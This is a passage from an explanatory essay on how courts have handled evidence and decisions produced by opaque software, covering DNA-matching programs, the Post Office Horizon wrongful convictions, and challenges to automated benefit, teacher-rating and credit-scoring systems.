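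The judges knew they were in the minority, as eighteen courts had rejected similar requests for TrueAllele's code. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* in 2012, a Pennsylvania court had accepted that validation studies could show the program to be reliable without the code, though there were only two such studies and Perlin had worked on both. Later courts cited *Foley* and then each other, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". By 2021 the prosecution could point to 36 studies, seven of them peer-reviewed. Perlin was an author of six of the seven and had advised on the other. According to one brief, Cybergenetics had since changed the program, so the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than any in the studies.

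A California appeal court took the opposite approach in the Chubbs case. In 2015 it reversed a trial judge's order granting access to the source code under a protective order. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* quotes the court's view that access "is not necessary to judge the software's reliability", given the validation studies and expert testimony. That may be right about most errors, but checking it requires examples of what code review finds and what testing finds, which two programs provide.

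### What the code review found in New York

New York City's medical examiner had its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which was simpler than TrueAllele or STRmix. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) classes it as semi-continuous, meaning it accounted for which alleles appeared but did not model their peak heights. From 2011 the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases. For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, the federal judge hearing Kevin Johnson's case, ordered the laboratory to hand over the code.

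Adams reviewed the code and found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. At each locus, it added up the frequencies of the observed alleles. If they made up 97 per cent or more of the alleles in any of four reference populations, the program left the locus out of the calculation without telling the user. Such a locus is weak evidence against anyone, since nearly everybody's alleles would be there. But leaving it out can discard good evidence for a defendant who carries a rare allele that was not observed.

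The laboratory had added the function in 2011, soon after it began using FST, when staff noticed a problem with the program's arithmetic. They took FST offline, recoded it and ran a "performance check", but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. A senior official later swore that the change had not affected the methodology.

After Caproni made the code public, Matthews and colleagues tested this by running FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7 per cent. They then compared forty of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, and found that the function shifted the results towards wrongly including those people. They found no sign that anyone had meant to harm defendants, and their study doesn't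 show how many of the 1,350 cases came out differently. Several of the researchers work for defence organisations or testify for the defence, but anyone can repeat the comparison because the code and the method are public. The laboratory still defended FST when it stopped opposing the code's release.

An ordinary validation study would probably not have caught this. FST had passed one before the laboratory changed the program. Running the new version on known mixtures would have produced plausible ratios, and nobody outside the laboratory knew there was an older version to compare them with. The researchers could measure the effect because they had code that let them turn off a single function.

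A judge could also act without seeing the code. Mark Dwyer, a state judge in Brooklyn, excluded FST results in two cases in 2014, two years before outside experts saw the code, and he kept excluding them because he doubted that scientists accepted the program. Nearly all his colleagues admitted the results, though. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method* describes a 2020 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence even though the laboratory had dropped the program.

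### How STRmix's faults came to light

The history of STRmix supports the developers' side of the argument. By May 2024, the developers' published list of errors, *Summary of miscodes*, covered fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio. Most had small effects. In one, the program reused the same random starting number for every analysis begun between midnight and 1 a.m. In another, a counter could overflow after about 2.15 billion steps, and in rare cases the program would then give a wrong ratio that might exclude a real contributor. The developers fixed that fault in one series of versions but later reintroduced it by accident.

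In the Pickett ruling, the New Jersey judges wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after a court forced the company to reveal its code, and that the program had produced false results in sixty cases. The program's makers disputed both claims two weeks later. According to STRmix (2021), users or the team noticed three of the fourteen faults known at that time when a result looked odd, and found the other eleven by repeating parts of the calculation separately. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and found none of the faults, although some were in the code they inspected. In the Australian cases behind the figure of sixty, laboratories had reissued 24 statements, some with exactly the same ratio as before, and all before the cases came to court. This is an interested party's account, but elsewhere in the same opinion the judges accepted that testing had revealed the STRmix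 errors first.

Code review missed faults in STRmix, and validation missed a fault in FST. Computer scientists who wrote to the New Jersey court in support of Pickett explained that software can give right answers on every sample in a study and still give a wrong one on a sample that follows a different path through the code. The Australian fault on STRmix's own list is an example. It occurred only under a rare combination of circumstances, and the developers acknowledge that they had not specifically tested for it.

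Reading 170,000 lines in a locked room with a pencil would be a poor way to find such a path. The order in Pickett was more useful because it was meant to let an expert run the code and test it. Developers who rely on testing have little reason to object to that except the risk of copying, which a protective order addresses.

### Two programs, one sample

Even bug-free software can give an answer that nobody can check. In a federal drug case in California, the defendant asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, and both STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the results and found that both programs favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending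 on the reference population. TrueAllele's lower figure is 50,000 times the STRmix figure. On the verbal scale that New York City's laboratory used, 24 would count as "moderate" support and 1.2 million as "very strong".

Part of the gap came from the data the analysts entered. Laboratories set a threshold and ignore any peak below it, and this sample was so faint that the threshold removed most of the data. Cybergenetics (2023) argued that STRmix had used only about 10 per cent of the data, and that both programs were right given their different methods and data. It also pointed out that the prosecution had hired Thompson. The ratios move closer together when analysts use more similar inputs.

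That reply is reasonable, but it would not have helped the judge much. A court wants to know how strongly the DNA supports one side, and the answer depended on a threshold and a model that specialists argue about. Thompson says such analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and calls for validation on samples that closely resemble the one in the case.

If the man had not touched the package, a normal validation study would count both programs as correct, because both results were evidence against his having contributed DNA. The study would not show which likelihood ratio to believe, because nobody knows the true ratio for a sample, even one a laboratory made itself. The ratio depends on the model as well as on who contributed DNA.

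There is a partial check. If the model is right, the ratio for people who did not contribute should average exactly 1. In the invented gun example, 4 per cent of the population would get a ratio of 20, another 3 per cent would get about 6.7, and everyone else would get zero:

(0.04 × 20) + (0.03 × 6.7) ≈ 1

A ratio of 100 or more should therefore turn up for at most one non-contributor in 100, and a ratio of a million or more for at most one in a million. A laboratory can test the first claim in an afternoon, but it will never have enough comparisons to test a claim about a ratio in the trillions by counting mistakes.

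This is a problem for one of the figures in Anderson. Perlin told the trial judge that a 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory had found a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, and estimated the chance of error for a ratio as high as Anderson's at one in 146 trillion. An error rate that small has to come from a calculation, and a mistake in the program or a mix-up in the laboratory is far more likely than that. The appeal court repeated the figure without comment.

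### NIST's review and the rulings of 2025 and 2026

The US standards agency, NIST, spent years reviewing how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. It published a draft in June 2021 and received 63 sets of comments covering almost 450 pages. The draft warned that complex mixtures with little DNA lacked "established and accepted criteria". In 2024 a federal appeal court cited the draft in *United States v. Russell*, a case in which the trial judge had admitted STRmix without a hearing. The final version, published in December 2024, omitted that warning but kept the warning that too little data was public for outsiders to assess the programs independently.

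The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the use of TrueAllele against Anderson in March 2026. Bove wrote that the law had never made outside review decisive, and assessed the software by peer review and general acceptance. Prosecutors had identified 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped write seven of those eight. The court left his role to be challenged in cross-examination. It also defined the relevant scientific field as forensic DNA identification, so software engineers' doubts did not count against general acceptance. The New Jersey judges had treated computer science as one of the relevant fields.

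Although Anderson's lawyers did not get the source code, they had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test on it. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five programs from other developers, all of which gave similar ratios. This comparison is the most persuasive evidence in the case, and it answers the worry that Thompson's example raises. Perhaps the defence's weakest point was that one of its experts had already examined TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, and did not connect anything he had seen to Anderson's result. He had wanted more access than he got, but the lawyers had not asked the Ellis court to let them use what he had found.

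By then courts had ruled for TrueAllele in all nine appeals and more than fifty trial-court challenges, according to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026). They have mostly ruled for STRmix too. In March 2025 the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude STRmix results in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro. The case involved versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0, both within the ranges that the developers list as having faults, though they describe these faults as rare or marginal.

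That month, by contrast, a federal judge in New York excluded the DNA evidence in the case of Tyler Johnston after a two-day hearing. Six biological relatives had used the comforter that investigators tested. Relatives share many alleles, but most of these programs assume that contributors are unrelated. The judge cited gaps in what the laboratory could do and the government's failure to give the laboratory facts it needed, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a summary from a defence lawyers' association that supports Johnston. The ruling returns to Neff's question in Gissantaner of whether the particular laboratory could get a reliable answer from the particular sample. The government has appealed.

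## The Post Office Horizon convictions and the presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, so prosecutors who rely on its output usually do not have to show that it works. In an American court, prosecutors who want to use DNA-matching software can expect to have to show this. For more than a decade the Post Office used figures from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults, to prosecute people who worked in its branches. The criminal courts kept convicting them, although the company that ran Horizon had been keeping records of the faults.

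### The rule that Parliament repealed

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a judge-made presumption that computers work.

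In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law, the minister Sarah Sackman summed up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may not have been working, the prosecution must prove that it was. Raising that doubt can be hard for a defendant because the best evidence of a fault is usually in the records of whoever runs the system. In the Horizon cases, the prosecutor controlled access to those records.

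### How Horizon produced a debt

The Post Office installed Horizon in its branches from 2000, and the computer company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who manage branches, often inside shops they own, had to use it. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If it recorded a £500 deposit twice, for example, the cash total would include £500 that no customer had handed over, and the branch would look £500 short.

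The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes what followed. Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon and had to phone a helpline. They also had to complete a statement for one accounting period before starting the next. The Post Office told them to make up any shortfall, whatever its cause, though their contracts did not go that far. Some paid with their own or borrowed money. Others entered false cash figures to make the accounts balance, which is itself a crime, so a software error could lead an honest person to commit an offence.

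Fujitsu held audit data that recorded every keystroke in a branch. When a complaint to the helpline reached Fujitsu's fault investigators, they opened a report called a PEAK, and the PEAKs fed into a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to the audit data, the PEAKs and the log. Fujitsu could alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and a transaction it inserted would look like the subpostmaster's own.

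### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra became a subpostmaster in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. She later said that Horizon showed discrepancies on every day of her training, although the trainer watched every transaction in the first week. When a shortfall of about £200 appeared, the trainer phoned the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office said it had no record of the call.

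In January 2008 auditors found the branch £74,609.84 short. Misra blamed thefts by staff and admitted that she had falsified the accounts because she was afraid of losing her job. She pleaded guilty to six counts of false accounting but denied theft. Her theft trial opened in May 2009 and stopped almost at once, when she suggested that errors in Horizon accounted for some of the losses.

Her lawyers then made numerous requests for records. In August 2009 Post Office staff objected to one because of the cost, since their contract with Fujitsu limited how many audit data requests they could make each year. The following January the employee responsible for disclosure classed an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because it "could be used as mitigation". That was a reason to disclose it, since English law requires prosecutors to hand over material that might help the defence. Misra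 lost nothing by the error, because the defence had supplied the article.

Misra eventually received some audit data, but the Post Office had filtered it, it did not cover the whole period of the charges, and nobody had examined it for bugs or signs of theft. As far as the appeal judges could tell, the Post Office disclosed no PEAK or Known Error Log in her case or in any of the 41 others before them.

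Unlike many defendants in her position, she had an expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, who wrote six reports for the defence. He asked whether a bug that had affected the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk could have caused her losses, whether Horizon's screens led people to enter the wrong data, and whether the system sometimes failed to process transactions properly. Without the error logs, he had little to test these ideas against. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu employee who gave evidence for the prosecution, ruled out the Callendar Square bug and rejected most of the other explanations. He accepted that he could not exclude errors in Horizon, but said they could not explain losses on this scale.

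Both men testified before the jury in October 2010. Misra told the jurors that money kept disappearing after she dismissed the staff she suspected, and her sister-in-law described lending her £22,000 to put into the branch. The jurors did not hear that, days earlier, the Post Office and Fujitsu had been discussing a newly found bug in the online version of Horizon, or that Jenkins had written a report proposing a fix. A note prepared for staff of both companies that year estimated that the bug was affecting about 40 branches and listed a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases" among the risks. The bug did not affect the older version that Misra had used, so it cannot have caused her shortfall. The Post Office has since conceded that it should have told her about the bug anyway, because the trial was about whether Horizon was reliable.

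Misra's lawyers asked the court to halt the case for lack of disclosure, first in March 2010, then at the start of the October trial, and again after the prosecution had presented its evidence. The court refused each time. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The day after the verdict, a senior Post Office lawyer wrote that the prosecution had managed to "destroy" the attack on Horizon, and hoped that the case would stop other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

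The presumption can hardly have decided her case, because the defence disputed Horizon's reliability and the jury heard an expert on each side. The prosecution's expert, however, had access to far better information. Her conviction helped to protect the system from later challenges. When the Post Office's board sought assurance about press criticism of Horizon in January 2012, it was told, among other things, that the business had won every prosecution that relied on the system's integrity.

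### The same system in the High Court

A civil case reached the opposite result. In 2017 the High Court grouped the claims of subpostmasters against the Post Office, eventually about 580 of them. A commercial litigation funder backed the case, which none of the subpostmasters could have afforded alone. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, has said that the Post Office spent more than £100 million defending Horizon, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript.

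The claimants obtained the PEAKs, the error logs and internal Post Office documents through disclosure. Experts for both sides could then work from Fujitsu's own account of what had gone wrong, and they agreed that many of the bugs existed. One PEAK from April 2001 concerned "phantom" sales that nobody had made. Royal Mail's own engineers had visited a branch and seen them appear, yet Fujitsu still blamed user error. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, did not need to read code to find that conclusion "simply and entirely unsupportable".

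Fraser gave his Horizon Issues judgment at the end of 2019, shortly after the two sides had agreed to settle. He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. He called the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "not remotely robust" and found its online successor only slightly better. He also found a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts throughout the period, though he did not decide what had caused each one. In a criminal trial, that risk should be enough to create a reasonable doubt when nothing else shows that any money is missing.

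### Appeals, and an Act of Parliament

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants, including Misra. In the three appeals that failed, the Post Office had argued that the prosecution did not depend on Horizon data. It conceded that the other 39 appellants had not had a fair trial. In 35 of those cases it denied that the prosecution had been so improper as to offend the court's conscience, but the judges held that the prosecutions had been that improper in all 39.

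The judges had seen documents that Fraser had not. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had vouched for Horizon in signed statements while knowing of at least two bugs. On Clarke's advice the Post Office set up a weekly call to collect reports of faults. Within weeks Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes.

Many of the 39 had pleaded guilty, so no court had tested the evidence against them. Josephine Hamilton admitted 14 counts of false accounting. The Post Office's investigator had found no evidence of theft, but its lawyers kept a theft charge open until she repaid £36,644.89, and would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Hughie Thomas had to accept that Horizon "was working perfectly" before the lawyers would drop the theft charge against him. Plea deals on these terms kept judges and juries from considering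 whether the software was at fault.

The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed further convictions that July, but it had to deal with each case separately. In 2024 Parliament took the extraordinary step of quashing the remaining eligible convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Ministry of Justice says only that "hundreds" of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014, but this counts prosecutions, not convictions. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* puts the total at over 900. Neither figure is official.

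The Act does not help people whom the Post Office prosecuted using Capture, the system some branches had before Horizon. Beamish told the Lords that there are probably fewer than 30 such cases. He also said that Capture relied on floppy disks that could be corrupted, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked because the Post Office had no information about it. The Post Office is nonetheless opposing the first Capture appeal. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders (2026) reported in June that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that these convictions are unsafe.

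### Whose failure it was

Horizon was less opaque than a neural network. An outsider given only the source code might have missed the faults in such a large and complicated system, but Fujitsu's staff could often trace a fault to its cause, and they recorded what they found. Fraser held that the Post Office could have learned through Fujitsu whether a bug had caused a disputed shortfall. A court order for the error logs in 2009 would probably have helped Misra more than any advance in explaining software.

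The Post Office had strong reasons not to look for faults in Horizon. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it wanted its money back. In an internal report in August 2010, Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, considered whether to commission an independent review of the system. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The Post Office did not commission a review until 2012.

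It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. According to Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall has argued that the presumption still left defendants having to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The appeal judges blamed the Post Office itself for effectively trying to reverse the burden of proof. Its investigators asked Tracy Felstead, who went to a young offender institution at 19, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?"

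Section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction even if it had still been in force. The Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was operating properly, and it could have relied on Jenkins, who ended most of his statements by saying that he fully believed Horizon would record all data accurately. A judge would have needed the error logs to doubt him. The old rule would have been more useful to defendants with no expert, because the Post Office would have had to produce some evidence about Horizon before using its figures at a trial. It would not have helped defendants who pleaded guilty under pressure.

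### Reform and the breath-test objection

*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, London, 2020) called for proper disclosure and more resources for defendants to challenge claims that a system is reliable. It was published after a request from the Ministry of Justice, which ran its own call for evidence from January to April 2025.

The ministry worried mainly about the volume of computer evidence, which now appears in a great many prosecutions, including those for driving offences. It noted that a revived section 69 could cover every text message and email. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and breath-testing machine was working, routine cases could stall over points that nobody seriously disputes. The ministry therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of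 an AI system. This would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which the ministry included photographs, messages, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts.

A breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal, and a fault in that calculation could lead to a wrongful conviction. Excluding breathalysers makes sense as a way to save court time, but the distinction between generating and recording evidence does not justify it, because a breathalyser generates its reading. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, also favoured a separate category for software-generated evidence and warned that reform would need monitoring, training for judges and a budget.

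Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment after a debate, according to Parallel Parliament. In March she proposed a version that largely answers the objection about volume. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In other cases the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. An undisputed breath test would have been admitted automatically, while Misra's challenge would have required the prosecution to show that Horizon's evidence was reliable.

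That approach still depends on defendants knowing enough to object. Baroness Kidron, who backed the amendment, asked how someone could do so "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, cited a letter from the justice minister Baroness Levitt describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The letter's brief summary is evidence against the claim that any such requirement would be unworkable, though it does not show how strictly courts in those countries apply the rules.

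Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and to leave the presumption in place. Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too, saying that the detail of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors would now matter most. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act (UK Parliament, 2026) in May, without her clause. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry of Justice was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

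## Benefit cuts, teacher ratings and credit scores that no one could explain

Post Office investigators expected subpostmasters to explain losses that Horizon reported. In some disputes over benefits, jobs and credit, courts have instead demanded an explanation from the organisation that used the system. This duty to give reasons can partly substitute for inspection. A judge who cannot follow a formula can still ask why someone's benefit fell, compare the answer with the records, and stop the organisation from using the result if the answer is inadequate.

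### How Idaho set disability budgets

Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live at home instead of in an institution. In July 2011 the state's health department told people it was cutting their budgets. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the department called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula. Recipients sued in 2012, and a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, blocked the cuts while the case continued. It became a class action for everyone receiving the support, about 3,600 people.

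Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how an assessor visited each person, ticked boxes on a six-page form and typed the answers into a program. The program then did simple arithmetic, starting with a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. For one claimant, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made other adjustments.

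K.C. could check the arithmetic, but that did not show whether those amounts were sensible. The department had calculated them from old records, which discovery showed to be poor. It threw out about 1,300 of the original 3,512 records as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. Staff eventually loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733, and nobody at the time found out why. In all, 79 per cent of the original records went unused. Winmill wrote that 66 per cent of the original sample had gone unused, but that is roughly the unused share of the records left after the first 1,300 were thrown out.

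The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and a lack of quality control. A large sample also doesn't help if the missing records differ from the rest. The department's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, probably because of a change in how it kept its database.

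Department staff estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of people, but the department had never checked the actual number. Before the department abolished the step in which a person could reconsider the tool's figure, 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets went up. People with unusually low budgets were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this is not the tool's error rate, but it should have prompted someone to test the tool. Like the Post Office, the department had a legal reason to avoid learning more about its own system. A manager testified that it had always intended to test the tool regularly, but had received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit.

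### What the Idaho judge ordered

Winmill applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, for how much protection the Constitution requires before the government takes away someone's benefit. The test weighs what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

The tool was bound to make mistakes, but people had no good way to appeal. Officials could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they did not explain refusals. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

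The department also kept the assessment booklet out of appeal hearings because its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, held the copyright and feared that disclosure would reduce sales and lead to coached answers. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but not copy them. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill found that the ban violated due process and suggested a protective order that would give people only the pages they needed.

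He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it took people's benefits away arbitrarily. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, and Winmill didn't try to decide between them. Instead, he gave the department 90 days to produce plans to

- let participants see the relevant parts of the assessment and use them in an appeal;
- find each participant a competent helper before confirming a budget cut;
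- define "health and safety" and describe the evidence needed to prove it;
- improve the tool, working with the claimants' lawyers, and test it regularly.

The parties settled the dispute over the formula itself. The *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho required the department to let people inspect and copy its budget methods and data without redactions, except for personal details and legally privileged material.

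### Teacher ratings in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers with a program it could not inspect, EVAAS, which it licensed from the software company SAS. The program estimated how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test results. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result under −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short of average progress, a standard error of 1 would give −3 and the lowest rating, while a standard error of 2 would give −1.5 and the second-lowest.

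The district set a target of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith considered whether teachers had a fair chance to challenge these ratings. SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores it received from SAS. The district admitted that teachers could not calculate their own scores. The teachers' expert had tried and failed, despite having much more access to the code than they did.

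Each teacher's score depended on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so a mistake about one teacher could affect the others' scores. A teacher would therefore need everyone's data to be sure her own score was correct. The district had told staff that it could not correct a single score without paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might change other scores too.

Smith relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. They could question the laboratory's director but could not retest the samples, which no longer existed. The appeal court found that unfair. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position, with a general description of the method but no way to test the result.

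The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this, but said that protecting those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. If the district could not make employment decisions fairly with a secret algorithm, it should abandon the policy, and SAS could keep its code secret. This avoids the argument over source code that has taken up so much time in DNA cases, because the court only has to bar the public body from using a score it cannot let people check.

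Smith dismissed the claim that the ratings were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness as measured by standardised tests. On the fairness claim, he only refused the district's request to win without a trial, and he did not find that the ratings were wrong.

The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) republished. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The district had stopped using SAS's scores the year before, so the settlement mainly protected teachers against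 the scores' return. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Two rulings that left the formula unread

Claimants can also win without showing that anything is wrong with a formula. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), disabled people challenged an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care. They won because the department had not properly given the public notice of the change and a chance to comment. A judge can check that without statistical expertise. But an agency may be able to bring back the same formula after following the correct rule-making procedure.

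In the Netherlands, government secrecy helped to defeat the law behind SyRI, a system that linked data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil society groups, a trade union federation and two individuals took the state to court. The Hague District Court (2020) considered whether the law was compatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

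The government had neither published SyRI's risk model and indicators nor given them to the judges, who said they could not determine exactly what SyRI was. They ruled that the law broke Article 8 because it lacked enough transparency and safeguards, and the state did not appeal. In Wisconsin, courts could keep using COMPAS even though judges did not know how it worked, but the Dutch judges held their lack of information against the state, which could have provided it. The ruling still did little to help people find out why the system had flagged them. ESCR-Net, a human rights network, reports that the court declined to order the government to disclose the models or destroy the data it had collected.

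### When a credit score counts as a decision

American due process binds governments, so it would be little help against a private credit agency. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies too. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

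A German woman, whom the courts call OQ, tried to use these rights after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received negative information from SCHUFA, a company that scores people on how likely they are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score either, since lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

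The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer a loan when the score is too low. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the scoring company would have no duty to explain it and the lender would be unable to. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law gave the scoring company, SCHUFA, a valid basis for its scoring.

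Under the ruling, a scoring company cannot avoid responsibility just because a person at the bank makes the final decision. But the judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Refusing almost everyone with a low score is enough, while a lender that often approves such people would be a harder case.

### An explanation that contradicted the result

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

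An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency sent nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court. The new judge appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

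In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for them to understand and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The agency also had to explain how it had reached the real result if this differed from the one it sent CK.

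If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot decide in advance how to balance access against secrecy in every case.

### Whether to believe the explanation

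CK could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent a plausible but false account of why her credit was poor, she would have had nothing to compare it with. An organisation that writes its reasons after a decision can choose reasons that sound good, and may not know the real ones.

An explanation that is easy to read and one that can be checked may need to be separate documents. CK needed a few clear sentences, while an expert needed the formula and other people's scores. The Court of Justice did not make the expert's list a minimum requirement. A judge or regulator who receives the secret material can use it to check the clear version, though most would need an expert's help. But when a judge reviews the material privately, the person being scored cannot correct mistakes in it, even though she knows the most about her own finances.

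The Court of Justice suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, an explanation that is fairly easy to test. Suppose a lender requires a score of 60 and an applicant has 55. The credit agency says that two more years at the same address would have raised her score to 61. An expert can check this by changing that one entry and running the program again, provided the agency has kept the version it used. But the statement could be true and still mislead her if the agency left out that moving to a richer postcode would have raised her score to 70. The expert should therefore also be able to test changes that the agency did not choose.

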